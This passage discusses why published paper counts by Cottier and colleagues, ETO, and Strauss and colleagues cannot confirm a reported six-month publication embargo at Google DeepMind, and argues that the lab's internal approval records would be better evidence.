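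The paper counts by Cottier and colleagues, ETO, and Strauss and colleagues don't measure this gap, so they can't confirm the six-month embargo at Google DeepMind. The company's approval records would be much better evidence, because they could show how many papers researchers submitted each year, how many the company allowed and how long the decisions took. A lab could publish those totals without revealing any research results.
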